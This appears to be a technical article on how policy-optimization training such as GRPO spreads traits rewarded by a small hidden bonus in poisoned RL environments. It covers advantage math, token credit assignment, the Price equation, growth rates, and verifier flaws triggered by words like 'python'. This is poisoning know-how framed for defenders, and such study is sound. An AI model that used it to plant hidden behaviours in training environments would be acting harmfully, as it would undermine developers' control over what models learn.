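# How policy optimization amplifies small reward bonuses for unchecked behaviors

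## What a poisoned environment rewards, and how training uses the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method in which a program scores a language model's answers and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers apply it late in a model's development, mostly to tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. Each training *environment* consists of a task and a *verifier*, the program that checks answers to the task. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing RLVR and describe the method as the basis of most open reasoning models.

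A verifier checks only part of an answer. For example, a program that passes its tests gets the same score even if it contains odd variable names or a catchphrase in a comment. A *trait* is a property that the verifier does not check. A *poisoned environment* is one that somebody has altered so that training on it teaches something its users did not intend. Here, the altered environment gives a slightly higher reward for a correct answer that also shows a particular trait.

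### One training step

Training treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common training method for RLVR. In each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes a *group* of $G$ answers to each one. The verifier gives every answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The trainer converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how far each answer scored above or below a baseline, and the optimizer uses them to adjust the parameters. The adjusted model then writes new answers for the next step. Shao and colleagues used $G = 64$; Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*,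 give 8 or 16 as the usual size.

The adjustment follows the *policy gradient*. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give, rewritten here for whole answers, it is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(x,y)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more probable. The trainer multiplies this direction by the answer's advantage $A$ and averages over the sampled answers. A positive advantage pushes an answer's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

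GRPO computes the advantage inside the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose six of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing answer gets −1.73. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The group mean replaces the second neural network that older methods trained to estimate a baseline, which saves a lot of memory. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which matters a great deal for small bonuses.

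Two further terms limit how far the policy moves. The first is *probability-ratio clipping*. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. For each token, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

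With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues added clipping because making several updates on the same samples often changed the policy by a destructively large amount. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the normalized score was −0.39 with no limit on the update and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2.

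Clipping limits how much a token's probability changes in each round of sampling, but not the total change over many rounds, because the ratio starts again at 1 when the trainer draws new answers. A rare token whose probability rose by the full 20% in each of twenty rounds would end up about 38 times as probable. Shao and colleagues made only one update per round, so in their run the ratio was still 1 when the optimizer computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect.

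The second limit is the *KL penalty*, the last term in the expression. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that pushes a changed behavior back toward its starting point, and many recipes omit it. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and the objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

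### What a verifier leaves unchecked

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching version of a code verifier. The function writes the model's program to a file, runs a test suite on it with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if the test process exits without an error and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the exit status. Math verifiers are similarly narrow. They extract the final answer, normalize its format and compare it with a reference, so the reasoning before the answer does not affect the score.

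Passing the tests is weak evidence even that a program is correct. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had two small open models solve problems from three coding benchmarks, then compared the results of each problem's public tests with the ground truth. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were about a fifth of the programs that passed on CodeContests, a quarter on LiveCodeBench and almost two thirds on TACO.

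Automated tests leave more of an answer unchecked when the standard is what a human reviewer would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some of the rejected changes did not work or broke other code, and others were merely verbose or ignored the project's style. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do, but it does show how much a test suite can miss.

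Better tests would catch more of the wrong programs, but they wouldn't discourage a phrase in a comment, because comments don't affect what a program does. Even a perfect check of correctness would neither reward nor penalize such a trait.

### A phrase in a comment

Take a set of coding tasks with unit tests. An ordinary environment pays 0 for a program that fails and 1 for a program that passes. The poisoned version also pays 0 for a failure and 1 for a plain pass, but it pays $1 + b$ when a passing program contains the comment "measure twice, cut once". The phrase is harmless, and it stands in for any trait that the tests ignore. Let $p$ be the pass rate (the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts) and $q$ the trait rate (the share that contain the phrase). If the phrase is equally common in passing and failing programs, the average reward is

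$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,(1 + bq).$$

With $p = 0.6$, $b = 0.1$ and $q = 0.02$, the mean reward is 0.6012 in the poisoned environment and 0.6 in the clean one. The mean reward of 1,024 independent answers varies by about 0.015 by chance, more than ten times that difference, so nobody would spot the bonus at the start of a run by watching the average. If the phrase later spread to every answer while the pass rate stayed the same, the average would reach 0.66, which on a reward chart would look like the model getting better at programming.

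The bonus has its effect through the comparison within a group. If one of the six passing programs in the earlier group of eight contains the phrase, its reward is 1.1 and its advantage is +0.76, compared with +0.54 for the other five passing programs and −1.73 for the two failures. Being correct still matters far more than containing the phrase, but the program with the phrase gets the largest push upward.

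Poisoning changes the all-correct group more. In the clean environment, all eight programs pass, so every advantage is zero and there is no update. In the poisoned environment, the program with the phrase scores above the group mean and the other seven score below it, so the phrase alone determines which programs become more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the gap.

### Three ways a trait comes to earn reward

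An *explicit bonus* like $b$ is always added deliberately, usually for a harmless reason. *ReSyn* (2026), which trains models on automatically generated environments, notes that developers sometimes reward a particular response format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage combined rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives small weights to valid formatting and function signatures and the largest weight to the correct final answer. These weights establish an ordering of total rewards, but the paper states that the token advantages are not guaranteed to preserve it after normalization. The update rule does not distinguish a designer's format bonus from a poisoner's phrase bonus,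 because both are extra reward for a property of the text.

A trait can also earn reward because it *raises the chance of passing*. Sometimes this is legitimate, as when a comment that plans the algorithm leads to better code. In other cases, the trait triggers a flaw in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi separate random verifier errors, which a model cannot learn to trigger, from systematic ones that depend on a property of the answer. In an experiment they review, Egashira and colleagues altered an arithmetic checker so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The resulting model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. That flaw was deliberate, but ordinary verifiers have such flaws too. In another experiment from the same survey, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that was prone to approve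 stock openings, and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

These two routes can be compared by their effect on expected reward. At a pass rate of 0.6, a bonus of 0.1 on passing answers adds an average of 0.06 per answer, as much as a trait that raises the pass rate by six percentage points.

The remaining route is *accidental correlation*. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that become more or less common although the reward never targets them. For any trait that one can read off the text, they show that the change in its average level over one update is

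$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ scores the trait in an answer and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplied that answer's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and it holds exactly. It accounts for a change after the update and does not forecast the next one. If good programs happen to contain the phrase more often than bad ones, an update that favors good programs will spread the phrase as well. Under GRPO the correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt, because the trainer compares each answer only with its own group. A phrase that turns up mainly on easy prompts gains nothing from their high pass rate.

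The paper's cleanest demonstration is a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but did not itself affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait increased when the correlation was positive and decreased when it was negative.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt and a reward for correctness alone. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. This experiment is a less pure case than the simulation because, with four options, a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing, so following it did raise the chance of passing.

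Accidental correlations occur in ordinary training without any tampering, so a defender who finds a strange habit in a trained model needs a way to tell the causes apart. For learned reward models, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) defines the *price* of a feature as the average drop in score after deleting that feature from a response and changing nothing else. The same test helps here. If deleting the comment lowers the score by exactly $b$, the environment gives an explicit bonus. If some passing programs now fail, the verifier reacts to the comment itself. If the score never changes, the comment was at most correlated with good answers.

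The causes also differ in how long they affect training. With pass-or-fail rewards, when every answer in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, so a verifier flaw or an accidental correlation has no effect in that group. An explicit bonus still gives answers with the phrase a higher reward than those without it, until every answer in the group contains the phrase.

### Questions for a defender

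The example raises three questions. How does the update rule turn a bonus of a tenth of a point on a handful of answers into something the model does almost every time? How large must $b$ be for that to happen, given that the model may write the phrase very rarely at first? And what *poisoned share* $f$, the fraction of training prompts that come from poisoned environments, is enough in a real run that mixes in many other environments that give no bonus for the phrase?

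## Why everything in a rewarded answer gets credit

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the verifier scores only the finished answer. GRPO turns that score into one advantage and multiplies every token's gradient by it. The words of a code comment therefore get the same weight as the code that passed the tests.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from the policy gradient, which credits each token with the reward that arrives after it. In RLVR the whole reward arrives after the last token, so the amount still to come is $r_i$ at every position in answer $i$. GRPO then subtracts the same group mean at every position. Before the division by the standard deviation, which is also the same for every token, token $t$ contributes

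$$\hat g_{i,t} = (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before the token. The multiplier does not depend on $t$. GRPO compares answers with one another, but it has no information about which part of an answer earned the reward.

### One group of programs

In the earlier group of eight programs, six pass and one contains the comment "measure twice, cut once". If the program with the comment passes, its advantage in the poisoned environment is +0.76, which multiplies the gradient for the function name, the loop and each word of the comment. Any reasoning the model wrote before the program gets the same multiplier.

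The phrase also gets positive credit in the clean environment whenever it appears in a passing program. The two environments differ only in the phrase's average credit over many groups. In the table, the phrase is assumed to be equally likely to appear in any of the eight programs.

| Program with the phrase | How often | Phrase's advantage, clean | Phrase's advantage, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
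| Passes | 75% | +0.58 | +0.76 |
| Fails | 25% | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.14 |

The clean average is exactly zero for a general reason. With pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient that Mishra and colleagues derive for a group with $k$ passing answers simplifies to

$$\hat g = \frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)\left(\bar\psi_{\text{pass}} - \bar\psi_{\text{fail}}\right),$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the passing or the failing answers more probable. Anything equally common in both kinds of answer cancels. The bonus breaks the tie, because a passing program with the phrase now counts for slightly more than a passing program without it.

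The average push of +0.14 is small compared with the individual pushes of +0.76 and −1.73. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into credit for the token's own contribution and credit that comes from the rest of the answer. For the phrase, the credit from the rest of the answer depends on whether the code passed. This credit is large, but it averages out when the phrase is unrelated to correctness. The phrase's own contribution is small but never negative, so it accumulates, though it takes many answers to become distinguishable from the noise.

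Tokens with the same advantage can change by different amounts. Raising a token's log-probability raises its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. The logit of a token with a probability of 2% therefore rises by almost the maximum amount, while that of a token with a probability of 99% barely changes. In the comment, most of the learning happens at the word "measure", where several words were plausible. The word "once" changes little because it is already nearly certain after "measure twice, cut".

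### Errors that earn credit

Ordinary training reinforces a lot of unwanted text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied answers that a small Qwen model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. They had a stronger model mark local mistakes in answers with positive advantages. The answers they analyzed at each checkpoint contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked mistakes, and GRPO reinforced all of them. One geometry solution reached the correct answer after a stretch of broken formulas, Korean text and the stray word "Daisy". It was the only correct answer in its group of eight, so its advantage was 2.65, the highest possible for a group that size.

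The counts show that mistakes keep receiving credit, but they don't show whether the model learns them. Lou and colleagues tested the effect on learning with a synthetic task in which they knew the best action at every step. Credit based on each step's own reward worked better than whole-answer credit in every setting, and the gap widened with longer answers, rarer good actions and smaller groups.

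### The Price equation

The average in the table is a special case of a rule that applies to any trait and any update. George Price published the rule in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the biological form, which relates the change in a trait to the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus the average change from parent to offspring, for example by mutation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the source of the covariance formula introduced earlier, derives the rule for language models. It replaces organisms with pairs of a prompt and an answer, and reproductive success with $\omega$, the factor by which an update multiplies a pair's probability.

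Let $s_t(x,y)$ score the trait at training step $t$. For the phrase, the score is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 otherwise. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score over the answers that the model gives at step $t$. An average over the new model's answers equals an average over the old model's answers with weights $\omega$. Writing $\Delta s = s_{t+1} - s_t$ and taking all averages over the old model's answers,

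$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T &= \mathbb{E}[\omega\, s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[\omega\, s_t] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s] \\
&= \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\omega$ averages to 1, because probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update. The only assumption is that the update does not make a previously impossible answer possible.

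The covariance is the *selection* term. It is positive when the update raised the probability of answers with the trait more than that of answers without it. The remaining term, *transmission*, measures how much the score of the same answer changes between the old and new models. It is zero for a trait that can be determined from the text alone, since a program that contains the phrase contains it under either model. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the model, such as the strength of an internal signal as it processes a given text.

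### What the equation predicts for a bonus

For a trait that is either present or absent, the trait level is the trait rate $q$, and the selection term becomes

$$\Delta q = q(1-q)\left(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0\right),$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. To connect this to rewards, suppose that the update multiplies each answer's probability by $1 + \eta\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r])$ for a small step size $\eta$. That is an idealization, because a real network shares parameters among answers and cannot scale each one separately. Let $p_1$ be the pass rate of answers with the phrase and $p_0$ the pass rate of the others. Then

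$$\Delta q = \eta\, q(1-q)\left((p_1 - p_0) + b\,p_1\right).$$

The difference $p_1 - p_0$ comes from correlation with correctness, and $b\,p_1$ comes from the bonus. Soubki and colleagues use *trait hitchhiking* to mean the spread or decline of traits that the reward does not target, and this covers only the first term. Both terms enter the update in the same way.

With a pass rate of 0.6, a bonus of 0.1 and a trait rate $q$ of 2%, one update raises the trait rate by about $0.0012\,\eta$. This increase is tiny, but it has the same sign each time and the factor $q$ makes it larger as the phrase spreads, so the growth adds up over many updates. The phrase does not spread if no answer contains it, because $q$ is then zero. It also does not spread if it goes with code so much worse that the bonus can't make up the difference. When programs without the phrase pass 60% of the time, programs with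 it must pass more than 54.5% of the time for the phrase to spread.

### Traits that spread without a bonus

The Price equation is an identity, so if an estimate from sampled answers matches the measured change, that confirms the sampling procedure, not a theory of training. The experiments by Soubki and colleagues are more informative about which traits moved, in which direction and how far.

The simulation described earlier used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, so the researchers could calculate every quantity exactly. All 16 answers to a prompt started out equally probable. Each update drew 64 of the 512 prompts and eight answers per prompt, so each prompt came up about 250 times. They varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the hidden quality of the answers.

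The rewards followed the same curve in every setting, so someone watching only the reward could not have told whether the trait was spreading or dying out. Sampling at least 64 answers per update was enough to bring the estimated total change within 0.0052 of the exact value, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

In the second experiment, which added a user's hint to arithmetic questions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each run made 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight answers per question. The researchers ran every condition with three random seeds.

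To measure a hint's influence, they asked 512 fixed questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and compared how often the model chose the first hint's option in each case. The measure is 1 if the model always copies the hint and 0 if the hint makes no difference. The model copied almost all the time when hints were right at least half the time, while the measure stayed near zero for the less accurate hints and for the control. In every condition, the final Price estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change.

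These results fit the covariance, because the model learned to use only the hints that were more accurate than a random guess. The model had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left no room to write out the arithmetic and made the hint more useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce a habit that the reward doesn't explicitly target, but not that a small advantage is enough to produce one. Even the 50% hint beat guessing by 25 percentage points, about four times what a bonus of 0.1 adds at a pass rate of 0.6.

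In the third experiment, the traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems for 20 updates of 256 answers each. From 32,768 features, they tracked five that correlated positively with correct answers before training, five that correlated negatively and five with almost no correlation. A feature's score for an answer was its highest activation anywhere in the text. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept each answer's score fixed and made the transmission term zero.

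Features that started with a positive correlation generally rose, those with a negative correlation fell, and neutral ones mostly stayed near their starting level. These changes leveled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving. The estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

In a variant of the experiment that trained all the layers, the same answer could activate a feature more or less strongly as the model changed. For the positively correlated features, transmission then averaged 55% of the size of the observed change. In one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised its level by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by 0.15, so the measured level fell even though training favored the answers that activated it. The importance weights during those updates were so uneven that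 the 512 samples had an effective sample size of only 6 to 12. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with fresh answers, and the signs held in all three runs. They also found a neutral feature whose selection estimate had the wrong sign in one run.

None of the three experiments included a bonus, so the prediction for $b$ comes from the algebra. A defender can apply the method to saved checkpoints to identify which traits an update selected. Soubki and colleagues list forecasting as an open problem because it would require modeling how the policy changes.

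### Whether finer credit would help

GRPO gives the comment credit for the code's success, so it seems natural to give each token its own credit instead. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, defines the credit of a part of an answer as the expected reward with that part minus the expected reward with a replacement, keeping everything before it the same.

Assigning credit by how much the reward changes when part of an answer is replaced would solve the problem for accidental correlations. Replacing a comment that merely accompanies good code doesn't change the reward, so the comment would get no credit.

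For an explicit bonus, accurate credit would make things worse, because the optimizer would need fewer answers to learn the phrase. Replacing the phrase in a passing program lowers the reward from 1.1 to 1, so the phrase would get a credit of +0.1 in passing programs and zero in failing ones, without the large swings that come from the code passing or failing.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) comes close to such a scheme for training with several rewards at once. It runs each answer through the model with and without the information that a given verifier uses, measures how much the predictions differ at each token, and puts the advantage from that verifier's reward mainly on the tokens where they differ most. In a database query where only one column is wrong, this keeps the wrong column from sharing the credit that the correct parts earned. If a phrase bonus were a separate reward,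 the method would probably put its credit on the phrase, but it could not separate out a bonus that was part of a single overall score.

Assigning credit token by token can weaken a bonus only if the signal for each token comes from somewhere other than the reward that contains the bonus. Lou and colleagues use the model's own probabilities, reducing positive credit for tokens the model considered very improbable in context and leaving negative credit unchanged. On four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO.

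They measured accuracy rather than traits, but the effect on the phrase can be estimated from their formula. At their default setting, the reduction applies only to tokens with a probability below 1%, and the threshold is lower where the model is uncertain. Suppose the phrase appears in 2% of programs, spread evenly over ten places where a comment could go. Its first word then has a probability of about 0.2% at each place. If the model is nearly certain of what comes next there, the word keeps about 28% of its positive credit, and its average advantage in the poisoned group falls from +0.14 to −0.27. If the comment could go in only one place, the word's probability would be 2% and it would keep full credit. The protection is therefore strongest while the phrase is rare and ends once the phrase is common enough for the model to expect it.

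*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. It gives more positive credit to tokens that depend on both the image and the question, because giving every token the same advantage would reinforce templates and formatting phrases just as much. Those phrases depend on neither, so they should get less credit under this rule.

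Many other methods only redistribute credit within an answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) rescales token weights to keep the answer's total credit the same, and the verifier's advantage still determines whether the answer becomes more or less probable. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also preserves the sign and average of the advantage.

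Such adjustments are often too small to turn an increase in a token's probability into a decrease. In a worked example from *VETTA* (2026), an agent picks up a book and examines it under a lamp. The step in which it picks up the book had an advantage of 2.35. The largest reduction the paper reports is 0.70, for the word "from", which still received +1.65. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds a correction to the GRPO advantage based on how much more probable a token becomes when the model also reads a grading rubric. If the rubric has no bearing on a comment, the correction is near zero and the comment keeps the advantage of the whole answer.

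### Why accurate credit is hard to get

The most direct way to measure a token's credit is to stop the answer at that point, let the model finish it several times, and see how the average reward changes. Zhang notes that the computation required grows with the number of tokens times the number of continuations. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on a set of hard competition problems, so eight continuations at every token would require about 184,000 extra generations for one answer. Methods such as SPO reduce the computation by assigning credit to segments of the reasoning instead of individual tokens, so the credit is less detailed.

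Estimating credit with less compute introduces other errors. A learned value network can predict the reward from a partial answer, but it is hard to train well on long texts, and GRPO was developed partly to avoid it. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, but if training adds up the scores, the policy can get more reward by writing safe-looking steps that contribute nothing. SPRO, another method in Zhang's survey, masks one step at a time and measures how much the chance of a correct answer drops. Because this measures correctness and not reward, a harmless comment would get almost no credit even if the environment rewarded it.

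Training records are not always enough to work out which actions deserve credit. Zhang constructs two situations that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards, although the same action helps in one and hurts in the other. Telling them apart requires restoring the exact state before the action and trying an alternative. This is easy for a single program, as in the deletion test described earlier. A defender can run that test on a phrase that already looks suspicious, but not on every possible phrase in every answer. The test is harder to run for agents that edit files or browse the web, because the trainer has to restore the whole environment as well as the text. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and plain GRPO would give all of those tokens the same weight.

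## How a small advantage grows over many updates

A policy with a single adjustable number is enough to work out how the small increases from hundreds or thousands of updates add up.

### A policy with one logit

Suppose that every program the model writes passes the tests, so that only the bonus distinguishes one program from another. A plain program earns 1, and a program with "measure twice, cut once" earns $1+b$. One logit $z$ sets the trait rate:

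$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The logit is the *log-odds* of the phrase. It is −4.6 at a trait rate of 1%, 0 at 50% and +2.2 at 90%.

The average reward is $1+bq$, so a program with the phrase has an advantage of $b(1-q)$ and a plain program has an advantage of $-bq$. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of including the phrase at a rate of $1-q$ and lowers that of leaving it out at a rate of $q$. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the matching rate and averages over the two kinds of program:

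$$q\cdot b(1-q)\cdot(1-q) \;+\; (1-q)\cdot(-bq)\cdot(-q) \;=\; b\,q(1-q).$$

Both terms are positive. Programs with the phrase push the logit up, and so do plain programs, because their below-average reward makes leaving out the phrase less likely. With step size $\eta$, each update changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \eta\, b\, q(1-q).$$

This formula is the Dr. GRPO rule averaged over many groups. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would change the result substantially. In a group of $G$ programs of which $k$ contain the phrase, the push toward the phrase is $b\,\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$, which is never negative. Its average is $\frac{G-1}{G}\,b\,q(1-q)$, so growth with groups of eight is one eighth slower than the formula gives.

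The factor $q$ appears because the model seldom samples a rare action. When it does sample a rare token, that token's logit moves by almost the maximum amount, as described earlier. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives the same rule for a single sampled action. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averages over what the model samples and finds that the expected change is proportional to the action's own probability. For example, a phrase with a trait rate of 1% gets a strong push in one program out of a hundred.

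A rare trait therefore grows faster as it becomes more common. At $b=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, the logit rises by 0.0005 per update when the trait rate is 1% and by 0.0125 when it is 50%, 25 times as fast.

### From 1% to 90%

Because each step is small, the number of updates is close to an integral. Moving the logit by $dz$ takes $dz/(b\,q(1-q))$ updates at step size 1, and $1/(q(1-q))$ equals $2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$. Integrating from the starting logit $z_0$ to the final logit $z_1$ gives

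$$T = \frac{1}{b}\Big[\,2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}\,\Big]_{z_0}^{z_1}.$$

The quantity $e^z$ is the odds of the phrase, which are 9 at a trait rate of 90% and 1/99 at 1%. The bracket evaluates to

- at 90%: $2(2.197) + 9 - 0.111 = 13.28$
- at 1%: $2(-4.595) + 0.010 - 99 = -108.18$

The difference is 121.46, so the climb takes about $121/b$ updates, or 2,429 at $b=0.05$. From a start of 10%, where the bracket is −13.28, the difference is 26.57 and the climb takes 531 updates at the same $b$.

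| Trait rate | Updates, plain gradient | Updates, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,028 | 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 870 | 34 |
| 10% to 50% | 266 | 44 |
| 50% to 90% | 266 | 44 |
| Total | 2,429 | 136 |

(Bonus 0.05, step size 1. Individual rows do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

With the plain gradient, the rise from 1% to 2% takes more than 40% of the total time. When the phrase is rare, the term $e^{-z}$ dominates, and the number of updates needed is roughly 1 divided by the product of the bonus and the starting trait rate. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% raises the total to about 20,500 updates. A chart of the trait rate would show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, even though the bonus stayed the same throughout.

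The total number of updates also depends on how the policy is set up. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give every possible answer its own logit. With two answers, one logit rises while the other falls by the same amount, so the log-odds move twice as fast as with a single logit, and the climb takes about 1,215 updates. The step size of 1 also does not correspond to a learning rate in a real run. Only the proportion between the stages carries over.

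### The natural gradient

The plain gradient is slow at low trait rates because a given change in the logit barely changes what the model writes there. *Natural policy gradient* corrects for this by measuring a step by how far it moves the output distribution. In the form that *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives, it multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ times its own transpose. For one logit this matrix is a single number:

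$$F = q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q).$$

Dividing the gradient $b\,q(1-q)$ by the Fisher information $F = q(1-q)$ leaves $b$, so each update raises the log-odds of the trait by $b$, whatever the trait rate $q$. At $b=0.05$, raising the trait rate from 1% to 90% takes 136 updates, because the log-odds must rise by 6.79, from −4.595 to 2.197.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for softmax policies this update is identical to multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm from online learning. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the rule explicitly. The update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A program with the phrase gets a factor of $e^{1+b}$ and a plain one gets $e^{1}$, so the odds of the phrase grow by a factor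 of $e^{b}$, or about 5%, per update and double about every 14 updates.

The update used earlier with the Price equation, which multiplied each answer's probability by a factor set by its reward, is nearly the same as a natural-gradient update, so its prediction for the growth of the phrase is a natural-gradient prediction. The plain gradient multiplies the growth rate by a further $q(1-q)$, which makes growth about a hundred times slower when the trait rate $q$ is 1%.

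Starting from a lower frequency also slows the plain gradient much more than the natural gradient. Beginning at 0.1% instead of 1% lengthens the natural-gradient climb from 136 updates to 182, while the plain-gradient climb becomes more than eight times as long. Trainers don't run the exact natural gradient on language models because inverting a Fisher matrix for billions of parameters is impractical. But the optimizers they do use also rescale the gradient, so the plain-gradient figure is not a safe estimate of how much time a defender has.

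### The slow start and the final certainty

Mei and colleagues study policies that choose among any finite number of answers and are trained with the exact gradient. They prove that if the starting policy gives every answer some probability, the probability of the highest-reward answer tends to 1. If several answers tie for the highest reward, as all passing programs with the phrase would, their combined probability tends to 1. The proof does not require a minimum difference in reward, so in this setting even a tiny bonus eventually moves nearly all the probability to passing programs with the phrase.

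They also show that after $t$ updates, the average reward falls short of the best possible reward by at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best answer has at any point in training. For large $t$, the shortfall is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. The one-logit model fits this pattern, since its shortfall $b(1-q)$ approaches $1/t$. The probability $q$ therefore reaches 90% much sooner than it reaches near-certainty. At $b=0.05$, going from 90% to 99% takes another 1,900 updates, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 18,000. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the natural gradient converges linearly, meaning the shortfall shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.

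A KL penalty would keep the phrase's probability from reaching 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that at the penalized optimum for a single prompt, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Without a bonus, the phrase would therefore end up as common among passing programs as it was at the start.

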